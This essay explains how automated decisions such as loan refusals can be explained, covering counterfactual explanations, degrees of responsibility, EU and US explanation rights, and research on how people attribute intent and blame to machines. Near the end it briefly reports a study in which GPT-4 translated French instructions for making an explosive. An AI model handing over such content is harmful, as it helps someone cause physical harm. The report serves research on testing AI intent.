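To estimate this probability, a program simulates the scene many times without the first ball. Each time, it adds a small random error to the second ball's path, because people can't predict such paths exactly. If the second ball went through the gate in reality but misses it in 90 of 100 simulations, the probability is 0.9, and people should largely agree that the first ball was the cause. An experiment with more balls showed that people also consider other factors, such as whether a cause affected how the outcome came about and whether it would have been enough by itself.

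A 2017 eye-tracking study by Gerstenberg and colleagues supports this account. While the balls were still moving, participants asked to judge causation often looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

Models A and B are like one of these pairs of animations. Both refuse the same applicant with the same score, and they differ only in what they would have done if the facts had been different. Most people can picture where a ball would have rolled, but not what a lender's model would have done. An applicant who is told "We refused the loan because of your late payment" has to guess what would have happened without the late payment. If she assumes she would have got the loan, she will be right if the lender used Model A but wrong if it used Model B.

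### How naming a cause shifts blame

The wording of a causal sentence can also change how much people blame someone. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky gave people one of two reports of an accidental restaurant fire. One used phrases such as "she ignited the napkin," and the other, phrases such as "the napkin ignited." People who read the first blamed the woman more and wanted her to pay more for the damage. They found a similar effect for a famous incident at the 2004 Super Bowl, even when participants watched the video.

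These were accidents involving people, so the size of the effect may differ for automated decisions. But a lender explaining a refusal has the same choice of words. "You paid late" attributes the late payment to the applicant, while "The credit record shows a late payment" leaves open whether she paid late or the bank made a mistake. "We set the pass mark at 60" would draw attention to the lender. All three can be true of one refusal, and the lender has an interest in avoiding the third.

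### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, which other causal explanations leave the reader to imagine. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organizations offer such explanations for individual automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

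Their method treats the explanation as a search for an altered case x′ that is close to the real case x and produces the desired output y′. For a model f, the program looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part grows as the output moves away from the target. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The number λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. The program

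1. starts from a random altered case;
2. adjusts it step by step to reduce the total, with the same kind of procedure that trains a model;
3. raises λ and repeats the adjustment until the output is close enough to the target;
4. starts again from other random cases and keeps the best result.

The different starting points may lead to different answers, which the lender can offer as alternatives. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

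The distance needs a common scale for facts such as income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on feature k. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and two years for job tenure. Raising income by £15,000 then counts as 1.5, and four more years in the job count as 2, so the program would prefer the raise. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

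The formula needs an adjustment for yes/no facts. If fewer than half of all applicants have a late payment, the median absolute deviation for late payments is zero, and the program can't divide by it. For Models A and B, it is simpler to count the changed facts and try every combination.

Under Model A, removing either the late payment or the high debt is enough. Under Model B, two changes are needed, and any two are enough. The search therefore returns two explanations for Model A and three for Model B.

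Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful one, because a person may be unable to make it. They recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts can change. Under Model B, the counterfactual about lower debt and longer tenure would be the most useful to the applicant, since both may be within her control.

#### What the search found in a real dataset

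Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The method looked for changes to each of five students' data that would make the network predict an average grade.

The choice of distance made a large difference. With plain squared differences and race restricted to its two recorded values, the program suggested an earlier grade average of −1.6 for a student whose real average was 3.7, and one of 8.4 for a student with 2.7. Grades cover a much narrower range than test scores, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small. With the distance based on median absolute deviations, the program changed only test scores and, for some students, race. One Black student with a test score of 28.0 would have had an average prediction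 if the score had been 33.5 and the recorded race "white".

A reader can understand the explanation without knowing any of the network's 941 weights. It also revealed that the network's output for this student depended on race. But the counterfactuals for the three white students, from the same network, didn't change their race. So an auditor can't conclude that a lender's model doesn't use race just because its counterfactuals never mention it. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias.

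### Degree of responsibility

A counterfactual search finds changes that reverse a decision, but it doesn't score the individual facts. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposed a score based on how close each cause was to making the difference by itself. In the paper's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each person who voted for her could have reversed the result alone. If she wins 11–0, no single vote could have done so, so each voter is less responsible for the victory.

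The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before this one decides the outcome. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before the result is 6–5 and one more vote would reverse it. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

Under Model A, changing the late payment alone would reverse the refusal, so the late payment has a responsibility of 1. The same is true of the high debt. Short tenure has a responsibility of 0 because no change to the other two facts can make the decision depend on it.

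Under Model B, removing the late payment alone gives a score of 55, and the applicant is still refused. If she had longer tenure instead, her score would be 40, still a refusal, but removing the late payment would then raise it to 60. One other fact has to change first, so k is 1 and the responsibility of the late payment is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for each of the other facts.

| Fact | Shapley value of the score, both models | Responsibility under Model A | Responsibility under Model B |
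|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | −20 | 1 | 1/2 |
| High debt | −20 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Short tenure | −5 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same for both models, but each fact's degree of responsibility differs between them. Under Model B, short tenure has as much responsibility as the late payment, although it lowers the score by only 5 points. This is because, once one of the other marks is removed, those 5 points make the difference between a score of 55 and one of 60.

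Part of the contrast comes from measuring the decision instead of the score. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the Shapley values of the decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 under Model A and 1/3 each under Model B, so they also differ between the models. But Shapley values divide one refusal into shares that add up to 1, whereas a responsibility of 1 means that changing that fact alone would have reversed the decision, which is information an applicant can use directly.

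A responsibility of 1/2 is less useful to her because it doesn't identify the other fact that has to change. The score also counts every change equally, whether it means correcting a typing error or paying off a large debt. It is more useful for checking a letter. If the letter implies that one fact alone led to the refusal, that fact should have a responsibility of 1.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what a person knew. Roughly, the degree of blame is the average responsibility over the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose a bank employee wrongly records a late payment. He knows that the lender uses Model A and believes that 10% of customers have high debt. The false entry would be fully responsible for a refusal in those cases and would cause no refusal in the rest, so his degree of blame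 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the lender then refuses the applicant, the entry's responsibility for that refusal is still 1. A letter that names the entry as a cause therefore doesn't establish how much to blame the employee.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

An accurate counterfactual describes how a model would respond to different data, but the world may work differently. Wachter and colleagues compare this to explaining a belief. Someone might consider a person trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. Her star sign explains the belief, since the believer would think otherwise if she had another sign, but it doesn't make her trustworthy.

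They also applied their method to a network that estimated the risk of diabetes. One of its explanations was that a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. This shows only what the network would output if a different insulin level were entered. She might take it as medical advice, though changing her actual insulin level might not change her risk.

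The explanation "The model refused the loan because of your high debt" is true if changing the debt entry would have changed the decision. But an applicant may also take it to mean that debt makes people default, or that paying off her debt will get her the loan. The model can't establish either claim. In the past loans it was trained on, debt and default may have gone together because job loss caused both.

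The word "because" fits all of these claims, so the reader has to work out which one the lender means. Miller reports that people find statistical generalizations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with a cause. An applicant who learns that borrowers with high debt default more often may therefore supply her own cause, such as that the lender considers her careless with money. A more precise letter would begin, "If the entry for high debt had been 'no' and everything else had stayed the same, ..."

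The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the applicant learns that Model B would have approved her with low debt and longer tenure. She moves to a better-paid job and pays off her debt, but the move makes her tenure short again. With a late payment and short tenure she scores 55, and the lender refuses her a second time. The counterfactual was accurate about the model, but it did not account for how the job change that helped her pay off her debt also shortened her tenure.

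Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave such connections out. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that people also need counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. The omission does little harm for that purpose. If the bank recorded the late payment in error, correcting the entry doesn't change debt or tenure, so Model A's score really would be 65. Counterfactuals are therefore more dependable for contesting a decision than for planning the next application. Even a plan that changes the right facts could fail if the lender replaces the model in the meantime.

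### What European data protection law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 27, 2025), recognizing "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result.

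An Austrian phone customer was refused a contract costing €10 a month. The credit assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the company's explanation.

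The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step in favor of a more readable explanation. It left the Vienna court free to accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The company must also explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal, if that assessment differs from the score it sent the applicant.

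The ruling nearly endorses counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The customer must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. For Model A, a letter that mentioned only the late payment would probably be insufficient, even if it correctly stated that she would have scored 65 without it. The lender should also tell her that the model used her debt and job tenure.

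A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU notes that its ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can still apply when a loan officer is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

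### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that expressly covers decisions made by people with the help of AI. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organization that used a listed high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals.

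The right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to systems such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's page with the amended text, *Article 86*, shows, so it keeps the Act's general starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that date.

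The right may still have little effect for now. Under another amended rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use when the postponed duties begin only if its design changes significantly from then on. Taken literally, this would exempt a lender that started using a credit-scoring system before December 2, 2027, and left its design unchanged. A court might read the rule more narrowly, but an applicant refused credit today has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

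An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. The Article 86 right matters most when loan officers consider a score but make the decision themselves, because that decision may fall outside the GDPR's rule.

### The reasons US lenders must give

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes this duty, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can't abolish it by changing its own rules. Under those rules, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the bureau's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

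The commentary also describes two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed, or below the average for all applicants. These methods use different contrast cases, but the notice need not state which one the lender chose.

For Model B, suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The two kinds who just pass, with 60 points, lose points for either a late payment or high debt and for nothing else. On average they lose 10 points for late payment, 10 for debt and none for tenure. The refused applicant loses 20, 20 and 5, which is 10, 10 and 5 more than they do. Compared with the average for all applicants, she loses 10, 10 and 2.5 more. Both comparisons rank late payment and debt above tenure.

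Neither method works directly for Model A, because the lender would first have to decide how to divide its 20-point joint penalty between the two factors.

A notice that lists only "late payment" and "level of debt" could therefore give Model B's principal reasons correctly. But the applicant can't undo the late payment, and she wouldn't learn from the notice that lower debt and more time in her job would together be enough for approval.

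## Reasons, intent and how people explain what an agent did

If a loan officer had refused the applicant without any software, most people would say that she thought the applicant would miss payments and wanted to avoid a bad loan. This is a reason explanation, which explains an action by the agent's own beliefs and desires. A writer can easily use the same words in a letter about Model A, the lender's scoring formula. The reader may then draw conclusions that nothing in the formula supports about the model's intent and who deserves blame.

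### When people call an action intentional

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published experiments on how ordinary people decide whether someone did something intentionally. Their participants agreed closely with one another, whether or not they had received a definition of the word. Five things matter to these judgments:

- a desire for an outcome;
- a belief that the action will lead to it;
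- an intention to perform the action;
- awareness of performing it;
- the skill to perform it.

People name the first four when asked to define the term. They require skill only when they judge particular cases.

A loan officer who turns down a risky applicant usually meets all five conditions. If she clicks "refuse" while trying to click "approve," she has no intention to refuse. If she wants to turn away future defaulters but picks files at random, she may turn one away by luck. People would hesitate to call that intentional, because she has no skill at spotting defaulters.

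In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar reports two preregistered replications of the first of the 1997 experiments, with 46 and 817 people. Agreement was again high, and giving people a definition again made no difference. People rated actions as more intentional from the point of view of the person acting than from an observer's.

Model A multiplies and subtracts, so it has no obvious counterpart to desire or awareness, but people still describe it as if it had both.

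### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

Malle later theorized that people explain unintentional behavior, such as a sneeze, only by its causes, but explain intentional actions in three ways. A reason explanation gives the beliefs and desires the agent acted on. A causal-history explanation gives the background that led to those beliefs and desires, such as the agent's upbringing, which the agent need not have thought about. An enabling-factor explanation describes how the agent managed to perform the action, but not why the agent wanted to.

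| Kind | Example for the loan refusal | What it implies about the lender's system |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "The system refused the loan because it expected her to miss payments and wanted to protect the lender's money." | It forecasts what she will do, has a goal, and chose the refusal to serve that goal. |
| Causal history | "The system refused the loan because its developers had trained it on old loans in which people like her often defaulted." | Its past shaped its decisions, whether or not it can represent that past. |
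| Enabling factor | "The system was able to refuse the loan because the lender lets it decide without human review." | Its output takes effect only because someone gave it that power. |

The reason explanation is false for Model A because its formula contains a pass mark and four penalties, but no forecast of repayment and no goal. The other two explanations could be true, although strictly a causal history leads to an action through the agent's reasons, and in Model A it leads directly to the formula.

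The sentences also direct attention to different people. The causal history mentions what the developers did, the enabling factor mentions what the lender allows, and the reason explanation mentions the lender only as the owner of the money. The lender has an interest in which explanation is used, just as it does in which cause is named.

Leaving out words like "believed" and "wanted" doesn't fully prevent readers from attributing beliefs to a model. "The officer refused the loan because the applicant has high debt" contains neither word, but listeners take the debt as the officer's reason and assume the officer knew about it. Some readers will make the same assumption when the sentence is about Model A.

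Words for mental states can be informative when they describe a system's internal representation, as in "The system thought your debt was $30,000." However, "The system read your debt as $30,000" conveys the same fact and does less to suggest that the system has a mind.

### Bad side effects and good ones

Judgments of intent also depend on whether the result was good or bad. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Half of the people read a version that was identical except that the program helped the environment.

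The chairman's knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories. Yet 82% of those who read about harm said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said that he had helped it intentionally.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did that intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why people judged intent differently.

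Later researchers found the same pattern in other stories, languages and age groups, but they disagree about what it means. The most direct reading is that people mean what they say, and moral judgment is part of their concept of acting intentionally. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, add that people apply the noun "intention" by looking at a person's state of mind, while their use of the adverb "intentionally" depends partly on whether the behavior was good or bad.

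Another account, which doesn't involve morality, is that people may regard any drawback someone knowingly accepts as something he brings about on purpose. The chairman accepts harm to the environment as a drawback of making money. Helping the environment is not a drawback, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

On the pragmatic account, people don't believe the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say so because denying it would sound like excusing him. If this is right, the effect should disappear once people have another way to condemn him. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported in 2021 that it did. Their participants tended to agree with a statement that the chairman hadn't harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly and deserved blame.

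Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, point out that someone might accept that long statement because of its second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements covering every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not, so a person could blame the chairman and still deny that he had acted intentionally. Only 20.9% ranked that combination first, while 52.2% gave first place to the statement that he had acted intentionally and deserved blame.

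In a second study, 250 people rated either one statement alone or all four together. The pragmatic account predicts that people will agree less with "intentionally" when they can also see the other statements, but the ratings hardly differed. These results are strong evidence against the 2021 finding. They are weaker evidence that people firmly hold the opposite view, because in the second study people agreed only slightly more with the statements that included "intentionally" than with those that didn't, and the difference could be due to chance.

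McGuire (2014) argues that the evidence supports a broader doubt, that the effect may show only how people use these words in thought experiments. If he is right, the percentages are a poor guide to what a real applicant would think of a real lender.

Suppose a lender's managers adopt a scoring model to reduce losses, knowing that it will cut off credit to most of a poor district, and don't care. Knobe's results suggest that many people would say the managers harmed the district intentionally. The company could correctly state in a press release that its only aim was to reduce losses, but this might not change that judgment, since the chairman in Knobe's study said much the same about profit and most people still judged the harm he caused to be intentional.

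### Taking the intentional stance toward a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player can't follow a computer opponent's calculations, but she can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect it to take an undefended queen.

The strategy can work whether or not the computer wants anything. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, stresses that in Dennett's framework a person can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that those beliefs exist. Two people who ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a robot should make the same predictions, even if only one of them considers it conscious. A person who says that her car doesn't want to start therefore reveals little about whether she thinks it has a mind. Datteri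 also notes that few studies of people and robots were designed to examine whether people think the robots' minds are real.

Researchers can use Malle's categories to study indirectly whether people attribute mental states to robots, by looking at which kinds of explanation people choose. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) states its conclusion in its title. Someone who explains a robot's left turn by what it was trying to reach has treated the robot as having a goal, even without using the word "goal".

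#### Purpose in explanations of self-driving cars

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected explanations of driving from 54 people. Each watched seven short animations, out of a set of 14, in which a blue car did something such as slow down before a hidden crossing. Half of the participants read that it was a self-driving car, and the others read only that it was a car. They wrote four texts about each animation:

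1. a description of what the car did;
2. an explanation of why it took these actions over others to reach its goal;
3. an explanation of how the situation influenced it;
4. a description of changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

The plain descriptions sometimes mentioned purpose, even though nobody had asked for it. A search found phrases such as "in order to" or "to let" in 38% of them. That figure probably overstates how often the descriptions attributed purpose, because the most common match was a form of "wait to," and a description of a car waiting for pedestrians to cross may only mean that the car is standing still.

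Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations, excluding the plain descriptions. On average, they rated explanations by goals and by influences slightly higher than explanations by changes to the scene. The gap was small compared with the variation within each kind. For the car at the hidden crossing, one participant's explanation that it had acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5. Another participant's explanation that it had just followed the directions scored 2.06. The best and worst explanations by influences scored 4.78 and 2.

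The raters also judged how much each text dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This rating was the best predictor of how good they thought the explanation was and how much they thought it helped them judge when to trust the car, even for texts that answered one of the other questions. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore suggest that designers of autonomous systems consider giving priority to purpose-based explanations.

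Their evidence for that advice is mixed. Explanations by influences, which mostly describe causes, scored as well on average as explanations by goals. The fourth task was also at a disadvantage because it asked for possible changes, while the raters judged whether the answers explained what the car had actually done. The researchers measured what people liked but didn't measure what they could predict afterwards.

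The quality ratings and the amount of purpose raters saw in the text did not differ detectably between writers who had a self-driving car in mind and those who had an ordinary one in mind. This is good evidence that people write about the two in the same way. It doesn't show whether readers judge the two drivers alike, because the rating questions always referred to a self-driving car.

For simple systems, other studies have found the opposite preference. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne with an algorithm that decided whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with a counterfactual explanation (for example, that the driver would have been under the limit after three units) than with a statement that five units had put him over it. Counterfactuals also help people predict more accurately what such systems will do. Model A is much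 more like the alcohol algorithm than it is like a car in traffic, so the preference for explanations that give a purpose probably doesn't apply to its refusals.

A counterfactual can also give a reason for an action by describing what would have happened without it. "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" changes the action and shows why stopping was sensible. For the loan, the second form would be "If the lender had approved the loan, you would have missed payments." This sounds like a fact about the applicant's future, which neither Model A nor the lender knows.

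### Blame after an automated decision

If people see intent in software, they might blame the software instead of its makers. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested how explanations affect blame in three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system either gave no explanation, explained that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or explained that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

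People blamed the developer, the company and the AI system about as much when the system gave the ordinary explanation as when it gave none. The sexist explanation raised blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. Differences between the three versions accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and 1% for the system.

The other two studies were set in a hospital, where an AI system judged that a patient with signs of a heart attack or kidney failure was not urgent. She either received medication after a long wait or died. Blame for the hospital depended mostly on whether the patient died, and blame for the developer mostly on whether the explanation was discriminatory. A death also raised blame for the AI system, but less than it did for the hospital.

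How much people blamed the machine was related to how they viewed machines. Those who pointed to the system's role in the decision gave it about 1.8 points more blame, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. When such remarks were removed from the statistical model, the share of variation it explained fell from 44% to 3%. Part of this link is to be expected, however, because participants wrote the remarks to justify ratings they had already given.

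Participants who pointed to the machine's role also blamed the developer slightly more, by about a third of a point. Lima and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the fear that developers escape blame when people blame the system. That seems right for these stories, though some participants may readily blame everyone, which could hide a real shift of blame from developer to system among the rest.

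The studies don't settle the matter for reason explanations, because no version of the story contained one. "Because Taylor is a woman" refers to a feature of the case. A fair test would compare it with a sentence like "The system believed that women make worse developers and wanted to avoid hiring one," and check whether blame moves from the developer to the system.

In the third study, some of the 538 participants read that the AI system had learned which patients to put first without explicit rules from its developer. The researchers expected this wording to make the system seem more autonomous and so change whom people blamed. It barely changed how autonomous people thought the system was, and it had no significant effect on blame. One sentence in a letter may therefore not be enough to change how a reader thinks of software.

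Some evidence points the other way. Lima and colleagues cite an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. They also cite a 2021 comparison of people with and without a background in AI, by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, for the finding that technical knowledge affects how people interpret explanations. A developer who reads "the system decided that you were a risk" may, without noticing, take it to mean that a score crossed a threshold, and wrongly assume that the applicant does too.

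In all three studies, participants thought the AI system had less of a duty to get the decision right than its developer or its user. In the first study, the average ratings were 2.66 for the system, 4.10 for the developer and 4.03 for the company. So people who are willing to blame software for harm still expect humans to prevent it.

### Definitions of intention that a tester can apply

Whether a reason explanation is true of a system depends on what "intends" means, and researchers have tried to define the word precisely enough to check. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone who performs an action intends an outcome if she would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

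Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. An agent that chose action a over action b intended outcome o if b would have been at least as good for the agent once b was guaranteed to bring about o too. In symbols,

value(a) ≤ value(b, with o guaranteed)

where "value" is the average result the agent expects, measured by its own preferences.

Suppose the lender replaces Model A with an agent that really does weigh outcomes. It counts a repaid loan as +10, a default as −100 and a refusal as 0, and it estimates a 30% chance that the applicant will default. Approving the loan is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so the agent refuses. To find out what it intended, a tester guarantees each result of the refusal in turn:

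- If there were certain to be no default, approving would be worth 10, which is more than 0. The agent intended to avoid a default.
- The refusal also leaves the applicant without a car. If she were certain to have no car even with the loan, approving would still be worth −23, which is less than 0. The agent did not intend to leave her without a car.

The definition thus separates aims from side effects, and it also counts intermediate steps as intended. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if they were already there.

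Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore lets a set of outcomes pass the test together, as long as no smaller set would pass. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive but which plays no part in her decision.

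#### Where the two definitions differ

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that a person can intend to affect something without intending what actually happens. For example, a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not mean to kill him. So they also required an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thought possible.

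Ward and colleagues show that this requirement can give the wrong answer. For example, a program that recommends videos might gain whenever the user keeps watching. It can hold her attention with addictive videos, but it gains most when she falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends her to watch only when she falls asleep, because that is its best possible result. Under the newer definition, it intends the watching that its addictive videos cause, but not the watching that happens while she sleeps. The newer definition is clearly closer to what people mean by intent.

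Neither definition matches every ordinary judgment. Knobe's chairman would have started his program even if the environment were certain to be harmed anyway, so under both definitions he didn't intend the harm, but 82% of readers said he caused it intentionally. The definitions fit better with how people use the word "intention," which Knobe and Burra found depends on the agent's state of mind.

#### Testing behavior from outside

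The calculation for the loan agent requires its preferences and its estimate of default, which nobody can read directly from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses only behavior. The tester makes the outcome happen regardless of what the system does, then checks whether the system still acts the same way. If it acts differently, the outcome was part of why it acted.

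They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. One program was trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. A second program, trained with coins in many places, changed its path when the coin moved, so it met the test for intending to get the coin. On the original levels, an observer could easily have given the same reason explanation for both programs: "It ran to the right because it wanted the coin."

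Model A fails the same kind of test. If a government scheme promised to cover any loss on the applicant's loan, Model A would still give her 35 points and recommend refusal, so avoiding losses was not its intention. The lender's managers might well tell their staff to approve every loan under the scheme, which would show that the managers were the ones who wanted to avoid losses. If the lender later retrained the model on loans from the scheme, its penalties might shrink, but that change would come from the developers and their training procedure, because the finished formula cannot respond to the scheme.

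The test is less reliable for language models. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a 2023 model. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message also mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. The test therefore implies that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance, which is plausible.

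In another case the test gave an absurd result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence, besides ruling out teaching him, made it obvious that the text was about explosives. Tests that insert words to check self-explanations have a similar weakness.

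The test can also count too much as intent. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with their first definition only for a system that makes the best choice under every change and switches only when it gains by switching. They accept that the behavioral version covers a very broad range of systems. Read literally, it implies that a thermostat intends to warm a room, because the thermostat turns the heating off when sunshine warms the room instead. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of a mind, but when a system that adapts as little as Model A fails it, that is good evidence that a sentence about the system's aims is wrong.

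#### Blame without intention

A lender that shows it never intended to refuse anyone wrongly has not cleared itself of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately, by comparing what an agent did with what else it could have done:

degree of blameworthiness = (increase in the chance of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The number N must be larger than any of the costs. A large N means that cost is a poor excuse.

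Suppose 4% of the late payments on credit records are mistakes, and a phone call to the bank would catch all of them. If a lender skips the call, the chance that it refuses someone because of a false entry rises from 0 to 0.04. If the call costs 2 units and N is 10, the lender's blameworthiness is 0.04 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.032. If the call costs 8 units, the blameworthiness is 0.04 × (10 − 8)/10 = 0.008.

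The probabilities can differ from those the lender had in mind. In another of the paper's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition, unaware of the danger because he didn't read the warnings he had received. The paper's analysis uses the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. By the same standard, a lender that never checked how often its records are wrong can't excuse itself by saying it thought mistakes were rare.

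### Whether systems should explain themselves by reasons

Supporters of reason explanations argue that people already understand behavior in terms of goals, so an explanation in other terms makes them do extra work. Knowing an agent's goal also lets people make predictions that a list of causes doesn't. Someone who knows that a car is heading for the station can predict that it will take another route there if a road is closed. Dennett holds that this kind of predictive success is enough to justify talk of beliefs and desires.

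Critics reply that words such as "believes" and "intends" imply more than a prediction. Ward and colleagues cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warns against using such words for AI systems because they suggest human qualities. Other scholars fear that if a system appears to have made its own decision, the people who built it and chose to use it could avoid blame. For example, a letter that begins "Our system was not confident that you would repay" doesn't identify a person the applicant could argue with.

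So far the fear about blame has less support than the critics suggest, given the results of Lima and colleagues, although the explanations in that study mentioned no beliefs or desires. The objection that a reason explanation may be false is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how readers react. Explaining Model A's decisions by what it wants fails Dennett's standard, because an applicant who believes that the model wants to avoid losses would wrongly predict that it will approve her once a government scheme guarantees her loan.

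By the same standard, reasons can be the better explanation for a self-driving car that plans its route and reacts to traffic. "It slowed down to let the pedestrians cross" implies that the car will keep its speed when the crossing is empty, which a tester can check. A language model that decides on loans falls between the two. It may adjust its decision for a guarantee in one letter and ignore a guarantee in the next, so each stated reason needs its own check.

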